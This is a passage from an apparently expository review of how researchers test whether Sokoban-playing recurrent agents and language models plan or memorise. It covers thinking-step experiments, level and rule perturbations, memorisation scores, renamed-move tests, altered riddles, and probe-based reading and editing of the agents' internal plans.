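They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. They also made the agent stand still for N steps when it was about to walk a cycle of N steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more, the length of a typical unfiltered solution, so standing still was mostly as good as circling for its later play.

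The original agent had no move for standing still, so the researchers trained new versions that did. Each ordinary move carried a penalty of 0.1 points, and standing still carried a penalty of between 0.05 and 0.1. The lower the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, but the total number of steps they spent either in cycles or standing still remained roughly constant. This total should have risen if the agents were only taking advantage of the lower penalty. They seem instead to have needed a certain amount of time and to have taken it in whichever way was penalised least. However, the agents with a lower penalty for standing still also solved fewer medium levels, down from 70% to 60%, and it is unclear why.

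*When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) explains theoretically when such behaviour is worthwhile. It analyses "thought actions", which change an agent's internal state but not its surroundings. An agent trained by reward should stop thinking when another step of thought would raise its expected reward by less than the delay would lower it.

Discounting helps to explain why the agent circles only on some levels. With a discount of 3% per step, a six-step delay reduces the value of every later reward by 17%. Six thinking steps raise success on medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, a relative increase of only 6%. Waiting on every level would therefore lose more reward than it gained, even ignoring the penalty for each step. This estimate leaves out the levels that the agent solves faster after thinking. Waiting is still worthwhile on a level that the agent would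 otherwise fail.

It is less certain that the agent circles *in order to* think. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to detect from the network's activity whether the agent was in a cycle. The probe scored 31% on a scale that penalises both false alarms and misses, compared with 13% for always predicting a cycle. The network seems to contain little or no record of being in a cycle.

The agent might also circle because the network has not yet settled on a route. On a test level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps along one, then turned back and took the other. Thinking steps would remove this kind of wavering too. The extra time helps the agent whether or not it has learned to circle for that purpose. Some cycles have nothing to do with planning. Once the agent has made a level unsolvable, it often circles until the time limit.

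### Search with a time budget

In an explicit search, the user decides how long the program may think. Levin Tree Search, which Guez and colleagues used on the hard levels, is guided by a network's move probabilities. It gives priority to positions that take few moves to reach and that the network considers likely. If a solution has d moves and the network gives the whole sequence a probability of π, the search finds a solution after examining at most about

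d/π

positions. Suppose a solution has 30 moves. If the network gives each correct move a probability of 90%, the limit is about 700 positions. At 80%, it is about 24,000. A larger time budget brings more levels within reach, and a better network makes the same budget go further.

The search solved 94% of the hard levels in ten hours, while a DRC(9,1) without search solved 80% in less than 48 minutes. The search used a weaker network, so the difference in success rate does not measure the effect of time alone.

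The DRC would probably not catch up even with the same ten hours. It would need more than a thousand thinking steps to use twelve times as much computation on a 100-move level, and Taufeeque and colleagues' network was already getting slightly worse after 16. A search also checks each move against the rules of the game, so it keeps any solution it finds. The DRC has no such check and can lose a good plan by continuing to compute.

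The effect of extra thinking steps varies by level. Taufeeque and colleagues tested their network, with its replacement output layer, on human-made levels. The network needed 128 thinking steps to solve one level, and it solved another with up to 16 steps but not with 32 or more. For most collections, two to four steps gave some benefit and more gave none. These gains are somewhat inflated because the published figures use the number of steps that worked best for each collection.

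Performance probably declines because the board rarely stays unchanged for so long during training. Bansal and colleagues' maze networks kept improving over many more rounds, but their training was designed to allow this.

### Settling, spreading and planning

The main objection to the test is that a recurrent network may need a few rounds just to process the board. Its memory is blank at the start of a level, so its first moves may be poor. A short delay would then also help an agent that relied entirely on rules of thumb.

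The corridor experiment is good evidence against the simplest version of this objection. If the memory only needed to warm up, the time required should be about the same for every corridor, but it rose steadily with length. A more direct control would let the network think about a slightly different board, such as one without the far box, and restore the real board just before play. The extra steps should still improve play if they only warm up the memory, but not if the network spends them planning for the wrong board. Adding the thinking steps later, just before a critical push, would also help separate the two explanations, since the memory would have had time to settle by then.

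Neither control would rule out a local rule that takes time to spread. A signal meaning "a box further along still needs a push" could travel down the corridor a few squares at a time and discourage the agent from blocking the entrance. More time would then help, especially in longer corridors, even if the network did not represent a sequence of actions. Dead-end filling in mazes works in a similar way. Thinking steps therefore show that the network's computation continues over time, but other evidence is needed to identify what it is computing. For this reason, Bush and colleagues looked at the network's internal activity and found that the plan they could decode became more accurate during thinking steps.

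Settling and planning can also be the same process. *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of the same name that applies one block of layers repeatedly before each move and stops when its move probabilities hardly change. On Boxoban levels that it solved, it used more loops when more pushes remained. With each loop, the remaining pushes of the best solution also became easier to predict from its internal state. The network settles by working out an answer, and how long that takes depends on the level. For a DRC, too, the useful question is what determines how long it takes to settle.

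### Networks that do not benefit

This test does not work for a feed-forward network, which has no memory and so computes the same output every time it receives the same picture. If the ResNet did not improve after six thinking steps, that would therefore not be evidence against planning, because it might complete a plan within its layers on every move.

Researchers have to change the design of this kind of network to test it. They can train versions with different numbers of layers or, as in Looped Actor, let the network reuse the same layers. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents trained with different numbers of computation rounds per decision. Performance often peaked at five rounds. In a set of simulated control tasks, extra rounds helped considerably with long-horizon problems, such as arranging cubes, but only slightly with navigation. Each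 agent was trained with its own number of rounds, so the results show that computation is useful for the task, but not that an already trained network would benefit from extra rounds when choosing a move.

A network with a memory can also fail to improve for reasons other than a lack of planning. Bush and colleagues gave five thinking steps to a DRC(1,9), which has one module and runs it nine times per move, and to a DRC(9,1), which has nine modules and runs each once per move, so both received 45 extra module updates. The DRC(1,9) solved only 0.8 points more medium levels, and the DRC(9,1) solved 5.3 points more. Yet both contained decodable plans that affected their moves. The DRC(1,9) may already do most of what it can within a single move, or its one module may be too limited to use the extra time.

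The plain LSTM's result is similarly hard to interpret. Memorisation is an implausible explanation, because a larger network of the same type solved 74% of held-out unfiltered levels. An LSTM could be using rules of thumb, or planning too badly for more time to help. A fairer comparison would use networks that solve the same number of levels when given no thinking steps.

### Why the gain is only a few points

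Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 76.6% of medium levels without any forced thinking, so most of its successes do not depend on the extra steps. It already solved 99.3% of unfiltered levels, so thinking could add at most 0.7 percentage points there. The medium levels may also exaggerate the effect, because Guez and colleagues selected them using the failures of an agent whose memory they erased before every move. This favours levels where it helps to carry over computation from earlier moves.

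However, the agent also has time to think in ordinary play. It takes more than six steps on average to put its first box on a target, and the network can compute throughout. The test measures only the effect of *additional* time, so the agent could gain little from it and still rely heavily on computation over several moves. In the corridor levels, the agent starts right beside the critical box and has almost no walking time, which may be why thinking steps make such a large difference there.

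In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) measured the value of this carried-over computation by training Sokoban agents with and without memory between moves. The networks were otherwise the same and did about the same amount of computation per move. With the smallest computing budget, the best agent with memory had four layers, while the best agent without it had eight and earned much less reward. With the largest budget, agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers, but those with memory needed no more than four.

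They also compared two-layer and four-layer agents, both with memory. The two-layer agent began with a less complete plan but caught up over the next few moves, and the two performed almost equally well. Successive moves can thus partly replace extra layers, even when nobody forces the agent to wait.

Some of these agents had memory throughout training and others never had it, so those without it may have developed different methods. To measure how much a particular trained agent depends on earlier computation, researchers could erase its memory just before its first push and count the levels it can no longer solve. If there were few, its successes would depend mainly on what it can compute in a single move. If there were many, the small gain from thinking steps would mean that the agent usually has enough time already.

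## Changing a level or its rules so that a remembered answer fails

In a perturbation test, the researcher makes a small edit to a level or its rules so that the old answer stops working. An agent that succeeded by recalling that answer should now fail, while one that works out its moves should succeed about as often as before. Unlike a held-out set, this test can detect memorisation on the training levels, where a high score could come from practice, general skill or both.

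### One extra wall

In the level below, the player has to get one box to the target in the top right corner of a small room.

```
######
#   .#
#    #
# $  #
#@   #
######
```

The level has two shortest solutions, each with seven moves, four of them pushes. The player can push the box right twice and then up twice, or up twice and then right twice. Suppose an agent was trained often on this level and always pushed right first. The researcher now adds a wall directly below the target.

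```
######
#   .#
#   ##
# $  #
#@   #
######
```

Pushing the box right twice now traps it in a corner, with the new wall above it and the outer wall beside it, so the level can't be solved. The solution that starts with two pushes up still works in seven moves.

An agent that replays its stored moves loses the level on its third move. A planner that looks a few moves ahead finds that the box would get stuck, and pushes up instead. But an agent with a simple rule of thumb can also succeed. Suppose its rule is to push the box towards the target but never into a corner without a target. It pushes right once, can't push right again under the rule, and so pushes up twice and then right once. It solves the level in nine moves without looking ahead. That is two moves more than the shortest solution, but the extra moves don't show that the agent isn't planning, because a planner may also settle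 for a longer solution.

The extra wall therefore tests for memorisation but does not distinguish planning from rules of thumb. A test that does must make the right first move depend on something further away. In the corridor level with the tempting first push, moving the far box one square, onto its target, makes that push correct. An agent that then switches to the tempting push must be using information from the far end of the corridor. It might still be following a rule for corridors of this kind, so the evidence for planning gets stronger only as the edits become more varied.

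The new wall would not block an agent that always pushed up first, so the researcher has to record the agent's own solution before choosing where to put the wall. A useful control level has the wall one square further left, where it changes the picture just as much but blocks neither of the shortest solutions. An agent that fails there too is probably reacting badly to an unfamiliar picture. A solver should also check that every edited level can still be solved.

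### Walls that appear or vanish during play

Bush and colleagues made edits of this kind while their DRC agent was playing. In a set of hand-made levels, they added a wall after the agent's first step, blocking the route along which it planned to push a box. They read this route from the network with a probe. Walls never move in the agent's training levels, so it could not have learned a routine for this situation.

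In all five examples presented, the agent's plan changed over the next few steps to a route around the new wall. In one, the agent had planned to push a box straight down to its target, but switched to pushing it right, down, left and then up. A stored solution to the original level would not contain this detour.

The agent was less reliable when a wall vanished and opened a shorter route. It switched to the new route in three of five examples and kept to the old one in the other two. Bush and colleagues conjecture that the network marks some routes as complete and stops looking for better ones. The wall vanished after one or two steps in the successful cases and after two or three in the failures, which loosely fits the conjecture, but five cases are too few to settle it.

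Keeping to the old route is not a sign that the agent memorised the level in training, because it had worked out that route only moments before and the route still led to the target. Unlike a new wall, which blocks the old route, a removed wall only makes it longer than necessary. To test whether the earlier plan keeps the agent from finding the short route, researchers could also give it the altered level from the start, with a blank memory. If it then took the short route, its difficulty would be in revising a plan rather than finding one.

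These examples show what the agent can do, but not how often it does it. Measuring how often would take many automatically edited levels and a score that combines the results.

### A score for memorisation

Xie, Huang and colleagues devised such a score for language models, which Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, call LiMem:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency).

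Accuracy is the share of puzzles the model solves in their original form. Consistency is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. Accuracy multiplied by (1 − consistency) is the share of all puzzles that the model solves in their original form but not after the change.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 36 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 36/90, or 0.4, so its score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. The table compares it with two other imaginary models.

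| Model | Solved in original form | Also solved after the change | LiMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies heavily on recall | 90 of 100 | 36 | 0.54 |
| Has a general method | 90 of 100 | 81 | 0.09 |
| Can hardly solve the puzzles | 10 of 100 | 1 | 0.09 |

A low score therefore suggests general skill only if accuracy is high, as Xie and colleagues point out.

A model that is merely unreliable can also get a high score, because it will solve some puzzles and fail the changed versions by chance. If it solves every puzzle with probability p, whether changed or not, its expected score is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, when p = 0.5. A score well above 0.25 therefore needs another explanation, such as memorisation or a change that made the puzzles harder. Comparing training puzzles with unseen ones helps to tell these apart, since a change that makes puzzles harder should lower consistency on both.

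### Knights and Knaves

Xie and colleagues used the score on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which every person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver has to work out who is which from what they say. If Bᵢ means that person i is a knight and Sᵢ is that person's statement, a solution must satisfy

Bᵢ ⇔ Sᵢ for every person i.

For example, Ann says that Ben is a knave, and Ben says that they are both knights. The only solution is that Ann is a knight and Ben is a knave. If Ben says instead that at least one of them is a knight, then Ann is the knave and Ben is the knight. The puzzle looks almost the same and needs the same kind of reasoning, but the remembered answer is wrong for both people.

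A program generated the puzzles and made six variants of each. Two variants changed the logic by replacing a whole statement or part of one, and the program made sure the solution changed too. The other four changed the names, the words for the two roles, the order of the statements, or the meaning of the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth.

The researchers then fine-tuned two language models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on these puzzles. All the puzzles in a training set had the same number of people. The two-person set had 200 puzzles, and each of the others had 1,000. Memorisation scores reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles, which means that a model that solves nearly all of them fails about half after a small change. Scores were higher when the logic changed than when only the wording did.

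Even so, the models got better at puzzles they had never seen, and kept improving as their memorisation scores rose. Training on puzzles of one size generally helped with other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing would solve one in 256. There are about 10²⁴ different puzzles of this size, so the training set contained only a tiny fraction of them.

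A model's memorisation score can rise even as the model becomes more consistent, as happened with Llama3-8B, because the score also depends on accuracy. Suppose a model first solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after a change. Its score is 0.32. If it later solves 95% and fails half of those after a change, its score rises to 0.475. But the share of puzzles it solves in both forms rises much more, from 8% to 47.5%. The model has memorised more answers and also become much better at solving puzzles.

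In another experiment, every training answer was wrong about at least one person. Llama3-8B still improved on unseen puzzles, which it could not have done just by storing wrong answers. Xie and colleagues suggest that it learned from the parts of each answer that were still correct. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the answers were wrong, but it did when no more than half were.

Memorising and general skill can therefore coexist in one model, and a high memorisation score on training puzzles does not show that the model lacks a method for new ones. It may reason only when it has no answer to recall. Xie and colleagues tried to predict which three-person training puzzles a model would still solve after a change. Given one puzzle the model still solved and one it didn't, a classifier using the text of the puzzles and answers identified which was which 63% to 79% of the time, where guessing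 would give 50%. The text evidently contains some information about whether the model will recall or reason.

Reversing the roles gave the most extreme result. The models solved almost none of these puzzles, and Llama3-8B's memorisation score was about 80%. But a model that had stored no puzzles and always treated knights as honest would fail in the same way. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that the models ignore the new definition because they associate knights with good character. So a rule change can produce a very high memorisation score even when the model has stored no particular puzzles.

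### Renamed moves and fake environments

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used rule changes to support a well-known claim about language models. It compared two ways of training a model further: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL).

One task was to follow directions through a city. During training, the model gave its turns as compass directions, but in the test it had to use "left" and "right". Before the additional training, it chose the correct action 80.8% of the time under the new rule. RL raised this to 91.8%, while SFT lowered it to 1.3%. The other task was a card game in which the player combines four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Success under the new rule rose from 11.5% to 15.0% with RL and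 fell to 3.4% with SFT.

A score of 1.3% is suspiciously low for a model that merely chooses badly, since even random choices among a few directions would often be right. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) investigated such failures in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, using Sokoban and the card game. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,981 Sokoban positions from levels with one box on a 6×6 grid. Each position came with a good move found by a search program.

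In training, the moves were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right". The test instructions gave them new names, such as 1 to 4, A to D, or arbitrary symbols. The levels were no harder, but both models dropped from above 90% to zero.

Lin and colleagues then built "fake environments", in which the instructions gave the new names but the game still accepted only the old ones, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the instructions. Qwen solved 93% of these levels and Llama 90%, close to their normal 98% and 92%. The models were still choosing good moves when the names changed, but they had learned to ignore the instructions, which had been the same in every training example.

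To correct this, the researchers replaced the four names in each training example with random words and defined each word. They also tried training on examples that included the reasoning leading to the move. The table gives the success rates for Qwen.

| Training | Normal | Renamed moves | Fake | 10×10, one box | 6×6, two boxes | 10×10, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves only, fixed names | 98% | 0% | 93% | 64% | 35% | 19% |
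| Moves only, varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 0% | 53% | 33% | 9% |
| Reasoning, fixed names | 100% | 22–80% | 3% | 53% | 57% | 28% |
| Reasoning, varied names | 100% | 97–100% | 0% | 74% | 58% | 40% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 55–76% | 0% | 34% | 36% | 10% |

Varied names fixed the failure almost completely, but did not help with larger boards or more boxes. Worked reasoning helped more there, especially when combined with varied names. Together they raised the original score on the hardest levels from 19% to 40%. But with fixed names, reasoning lowered Qwen's score on large boards with one box from 64% to 53%, although Lin and colleagues describe the benefit as consistent.

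Tests in the fake environments show that the failure comes from how the models read instructions. They do not show how the models choose their moves, because a model that recalled a move for each familiar position would produce the same pattern of results as one that planned, if both had learned to answer only in the old words.

In the card game, a model can fail under a new rule for reasons besides ignoring the instructions. When jacks, queens and kings counted as 5 or 7, training on varied card values raised Qwen's success from about 24% to 70%. But when they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as in Chu and colleagues' test, Qwen reached only 7%, and Llama did no better. No training value exceeded 10, so the new rule required arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers as well as attention to the instructions. With worked reasoning, both models reached 86%, even without training on varied values.

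Lin and colleagues conclude that SFT with suitable data can match or exceed RL. The comparison somewhat favours SFT. The worked reasoning came from another model that had learned the task through RL, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. Their RL version of Llama was a weak baseline, solving just 43% of the normal Sokoban levels. They also chose the best version of each model by its average score on the same tests, and they studied only two tasks and two models. These limitations don't affect their explanation of the zero scores.

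### What renaming measures

If renaming terms leaves a puzzle unchanged, any drop in success must come from how the model handles language. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) tested this in BlocksWorld by renaming the terms that describe the blocks and their positions. The possible moves and the shortest solutions stayed the same. As the share of renamed terms rose from none to all, the share of valid plans fell from 67.5% to 40.0%. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed moves and more moves that the rules did not allow at that point.

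Replacing every name in a planning problem with a random string affects some models much more than others. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested this on newly generated problems. Of 45 Sokoban levels, DeepSeek-R1 solved 10 with ordinary names and none with random ones. GPT-5 dropped from 15 to 7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only from 15 to 14. A conventional planning program solved 22 either way, because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

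Gemini may have relied on what it knew about Sokoban to solve the renamed levels. Random names don't hide the game's structure, and it often identified Sokoban in its written reasoning as a grid on which something pushes boxes. But recognition cannot fully explain its performance, because in four other kinds of problem that it never identified, it solved only one to four fewer of the 45 tasks when the names were random.

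Renaming tests do not apply directly to a small Sokoban agent such as the DRC, because it does not read words. The nearest equivalent would be to change the direction in which each output moves the player. But the agent receives no instructions, so it could discover the change only by trying its moves, and would fail at first even if it planned well.

### Familiar puzzles with different answers

Other researchers change puzzles that are very probably in a language model's training data so that the usual answer is wrong. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) made 149 variants of 25 classic logic puzzles and riddles, and tested eleven models. The best models solved nearly all the originals but far fewer of the variants: o3 solved 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

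In one original puzzle, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random and walk along the edges. The chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all walk the same way and never collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models still answered 3/4.

This looks like recall, but the wording is odd enough that a careful reader might suspect a mistake. One model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as picking a direction at random. It had detected the change and corrected it, which is a different failure from missing it.

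Some of the official answers are also debatable. One riddle asks whether a condemned man would be safest in a room with raging fires, one with armed shooters, or one with lions that have not eaten for three days. The models chose the lions, reasoning that they would be dead. Three days without food does not kill a lion, so this reasoning probably comes from the well-known version with a much longer fast. But the official answer is the room with fires, which is hardly safer. The scores therefore count both recalled answers and disagreements about what the puzzle means as errors.

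Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, dealt with two of these problems by also testing people and by measuring how well the models remembered each riddle. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. One riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version the cowboy leaves on Monday, so the dates make sense without a trick.

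Without extended reasoning, nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 human participants scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The altered riddles were easier for people, so it is unlikely that the models failed because the edits had made the questions harder.

The researchers measured memory by giving the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asking them to continue it word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is stronger evidence of recall than the drop in scores alone, because a riddle that was easy or hard to understand should have raised or lowered scores on both versions.

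More reasoning helps with such puzzles but does not always prevent remembered answers. In PHANTOM RECALL, o3, which reasons at length before answering, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o failed and failed only three that GPT-4o solved. They are different models, so reasoning time may not be the only cause. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that o3 and Qwen3-32B fall back on familiar solutions when a problem has been altered, including in a version of the Tower of Hanoi, even when they have understood the new conditions.

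### Edits that change the difficulty

In Sokoban, there are no results from human players to show that an edited level is as easy as the original. Solution length and the amount of search a solver needs are only rough substitutes for such results.

Debnath and colleagues tested an estimate that takes less computation. It adds up the number of actions needed to reach each part of the goal, ignoring anything that an action undoes. In three kinds of planning problem, its ranking of puzzles closely matched their ranking by solution length, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. But it would be a poor guide to edited Sokoban levels. It treats a pushed box as still being on its old square, so no push is irreversible and the estimate misses traps that a new wall can create.

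*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that all the models tested played worse as positions became less like those likely to be in their training data. Memorisation would produce this decline, but unfamiliar positions may also be harder to play. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test whether a player whose skill does not depend on familiarity, such as a search program, also does worse on the unfamiliar positions.

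Success after an edit can be misleading too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied tests in which a language model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Models keep much of their accuracy even after researchers remove all the nouns or shuffle the words. The study found no link between this robustness and exposure to the test, so memorisation does not seem to explain it. The edits had left other cues to the answer in the sentences.

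The same can happen in Sokoban if the edits are random. Most new walls land on squares that the agent's solution never uses, so an agent that replays stored moves would still solve most of the edited levels. A high consistency score on such levels would depend more on where the walls went than on how the agent plays.

If the rules of Sokoban change, an agent that plans may still fail because it doesn't know the new rules. Suppose the player can now pull boxes as well as push them. A language model can read this in its instructions, but a DRC agent learned the rules only through practice, so even if it planned perfectly, it would keep using the old rules until it had tried a pull. A fairer test would let the agent practise under the new rule and compare how many steps it needs to recover with how many a new network needs to learn from scratch. That would measure how much of what the agent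 had learned carries over to the new game, so it would test learning as well as planning.

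## Checking the tests against what happens inside the network

An agent could use extra time well, find a way round a new wall and solve larger boards either by planning or by following a large enough stock of rules of thumb. Researchers can also look inside the network for a record of the agent's future moves. A planner should hold this record before it makes the moves, while a rule that leads straight from the position to the next move doesn't need one. If the agent is planning, the record should change when those moves would turn out badly, and editing the record should change what the agent does.

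### Reading a plan from one square

Researchers usually use probes, which they train to read one fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Bush and colleagues used probes to predict two things about every square of the board. The first is whether the player will later push a box off the square and, if so, the direction of the next such push. The second is whether the player will step onto the square and, if so, from which side. The possible answers for each are up, down, left, right and never.

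In the corridor level with the tempting first push, the player solves the puzzle by pushing the near box up, later bringing it back down and finally pushing it right. The correct answer for the box's starting square is therefore "up" at the beginning, and "right" only after the first push. For an agent about to fall into the trap, the answer is "right" from the start. A probe on this one square could therefore show, before the agent moves, whether it is heading for the solution or the trap.

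The probe itself does very little. Each memory module of the DRC holds 32 numbers for each square, written here as g. For each answer k, the probe has its own 32 weights, wₖ, and computes the score

wₖ · g,

which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score wins. With only 160 weights in total, the probe has little room to solve the puzzle itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw contents of the square instead of the network's activations.

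The correct answer for box pushes is "never" on roughly 90% of squares, so a useless probe could be right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore use the F1 score, which for each answer is

F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

P is the share of the probe's predictions of a given answer that are correct, and R is the share of that answer's true cases that the probe finds. The box probe on the second memory module scored about 0.93 on average over the five answers, while the probe on the raw contents scored 0.25. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the box probe's input raised its score only to 0.95, so the network stores most of what it represents about a square's future at the matching place in its memory.

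An agent that had memorised a solution would also encode its upcoming moves in its activations, so a high probe score can show planning only on levels the agent never trained on. The scores above come from 1,000 attempts at held-out validation levels, which include too few near-copies of training levels to explain the results.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of moves. They trained larger probes, with 10,240 weights, to read the agent's move one to ten steps ahead from the whole memory. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The plan is evidently more like a map with arrows than a list of instructions. Such a map doesn't show the order in which the agent will push the boxes.

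### How the decoded plan develops

Probes can also show a plan as it forms. In the levels with long corridors, the agent's decoded path at first led straight into the near box, which would have pushed the box onto the tempting target. During the thinking steps, a path grew backwards from the far box towards the entrance. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed and the agent pushed the near box out of the way.

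One objection to the thinking-step test is that the extra time might only let a warning signal spread along the corridor. Bush and colleagues give five examples in which a path spread instead, and the agent then walked it. This helps answer the objection, but five examples don't make clear how often this happens.

Decoded plans also help test whether the agent walks in circles to gain time. On hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the box plan had an F1 score of 51% when a circle began, compared with 68% at the same time step in attempts without one. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during circles and 0.60 points otherwise. The agent therefore tends to circle when its plan is poor, as expected if it needed time. The faster improvement is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve.

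### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the network never uses. To find out whether a decoded plan matters, researchers change the activations and see whether the agent's behaviour follows. Bush and colleagues did this by adding the probe's weights for the answer they wanted to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

This raises the score for answer k. If the network uses the same information as the probe, the agent should act as if it had planned k there.

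The researchers made 200 levels in which the player could take either a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which one box could take either a short or a long route to a target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights along the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

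| Memory module edited | Player's path: trained probe | Player's path: random weights | Box's path: trained probe | Box's path: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random weights on the player's path varied widely, with a standard deviation of 38 points across five sets at the third module, so some random edits must have worked often. This may be because almost any disturbance can push the agent off the short path. The box result at the third module is more convincing, because random weights almost never worked in that test.

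These edits show that the agent's moves depend on the decoded plan. An agent following a stored route could be diverted in the same way, so the edits do not show that the network evaluates where the plan leads.

Bush and colleagues also compared versions of the network saved every million steps over the first 50 million steps of training. Versions whose plans were easier to decode gained more from five thinking steps on medium levels. This is consistent with the extra time improving the plan, but most things about a network improve early in training, so two unrelated abilities could improve together. Comparing several networks after the same amount of training would be a stronger test.

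### The same tests on hard levels

These edits used hand-made levels with two obvious routes. Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test with their own DRC(3,3) on the hard Boxoban levels. Their box probe, which read all three memory modules, reached an F1 score of 86.4%. It correctly predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

The hard levels were new to the agent, so stored solutions cannot explain this either. However, the researchers checked the probe on a held-out fifth of the time steps rather than on held-out levels. It could therefore have trained on other moments of the same attempts, which may have raised its score somewhat.

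Their edit was more precise than simple addition. If h is the activations at a square and p the probe's weights for the wanted direction, the new activations are

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h · p)/‖p‖².

This adds just enough to raise the score to a chosen level α, and nothing if the score is already that high. They also set the scores for the other answers to zero.

After the edits, the agent pushed the box in the new direction in 49.3% of cases. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the edits seemed to work only when they did not lead to a simple deadlock, such as a box stuck against a wall. They therefore also measured how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked, and found that this happened 82.5% of the time.

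If the network resists edits that would cause a deadlock, that would be good evidence that it checks consequences. The rise to 82.5% doesn't show this, because three independent tries with a 49.3% chance each would succeed at least once in 87% of cases. Sorting the failed edits by whether the new push would have caused a deadlock would test the idea directly.

The two teams got very different results when they edited the player's path. The edits worked in only 7.1% of cases on hard levels, compared with more than 90% on hand-made ones. The main reason is probably that the player's path matters only while the player is walking freely. When the player is pushing a box, the box's route determines the move. The hand-made levels tested a long walk, with edits to many squares, while the hard levels included many pushes.

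### The dispute over search

Both teams agree that the DRC holds a plan and acts on it, but they disagreed about whether it finds the plan by search. Bush and colleagues describe the process as parallel bidirectional search, in which several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, until they meet. Growing routes from both ends roughly halves the number of rounds needed to connect a box to a target.

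They also report signs that the network evaluates its routes. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have cut the player off from another box. Within a few rounds of computation, the plan changed to a longer route that left the way open. In other levels, the decoded plans sent two boxes to the same target until the plan for one of them changed.

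These first routes may have been only rough drafts that later computation overwrote without testing. The experiments in which a wall appeared during play are better evidence of testing, because the plan changed after the wall blocked a workable route. But agents do not always resolve conflicts between boxes. On one medium level, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent kept taking a box off a target to make room for another, then swapping them again.

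In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with "low confidence", that the network does not search in their stricter sense, which requires comparing several plans. They saw plans change over time, but found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or compares their values.

To look for values of different routes, the researchers trained probes to read the network's estimate of future reward. A probe on the whole memory explained at least 97.7% of the variation in the estimate. Probes on single squares explained 41% to 79%, depending on the module, and the researchers saw no pattern that matched the route values. Averaging the memory over the board worked almost as well as using all of it. The researchers suggest that the estimate mostly reflects how many squares the player still has to cross.

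This is weak evidence against search, because a probe can detect only what researchers train it to detect. When Bush and colleagues studied a DRC trained on a small game based on *Pac-Man*, their usual probe for the player's path found little, but a version limited to the next 16 steps found a partial plan. In that game, the agent seemed to plan only as far as a nearby goal.

### What the weights revealed

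Taufeeque and colleagues examined the network's weights in their follow-up on "path channels". A decoded plan shows only what happened on one level, but the weights stay the same on every level, so examining them can reveal a general method.

The team inspected all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number per square. In 20 of them, a high number on a square means a box there will move in a particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. Of the rest, some represent the next move or the positions of objects, and the team could not identify a meaning for 21.

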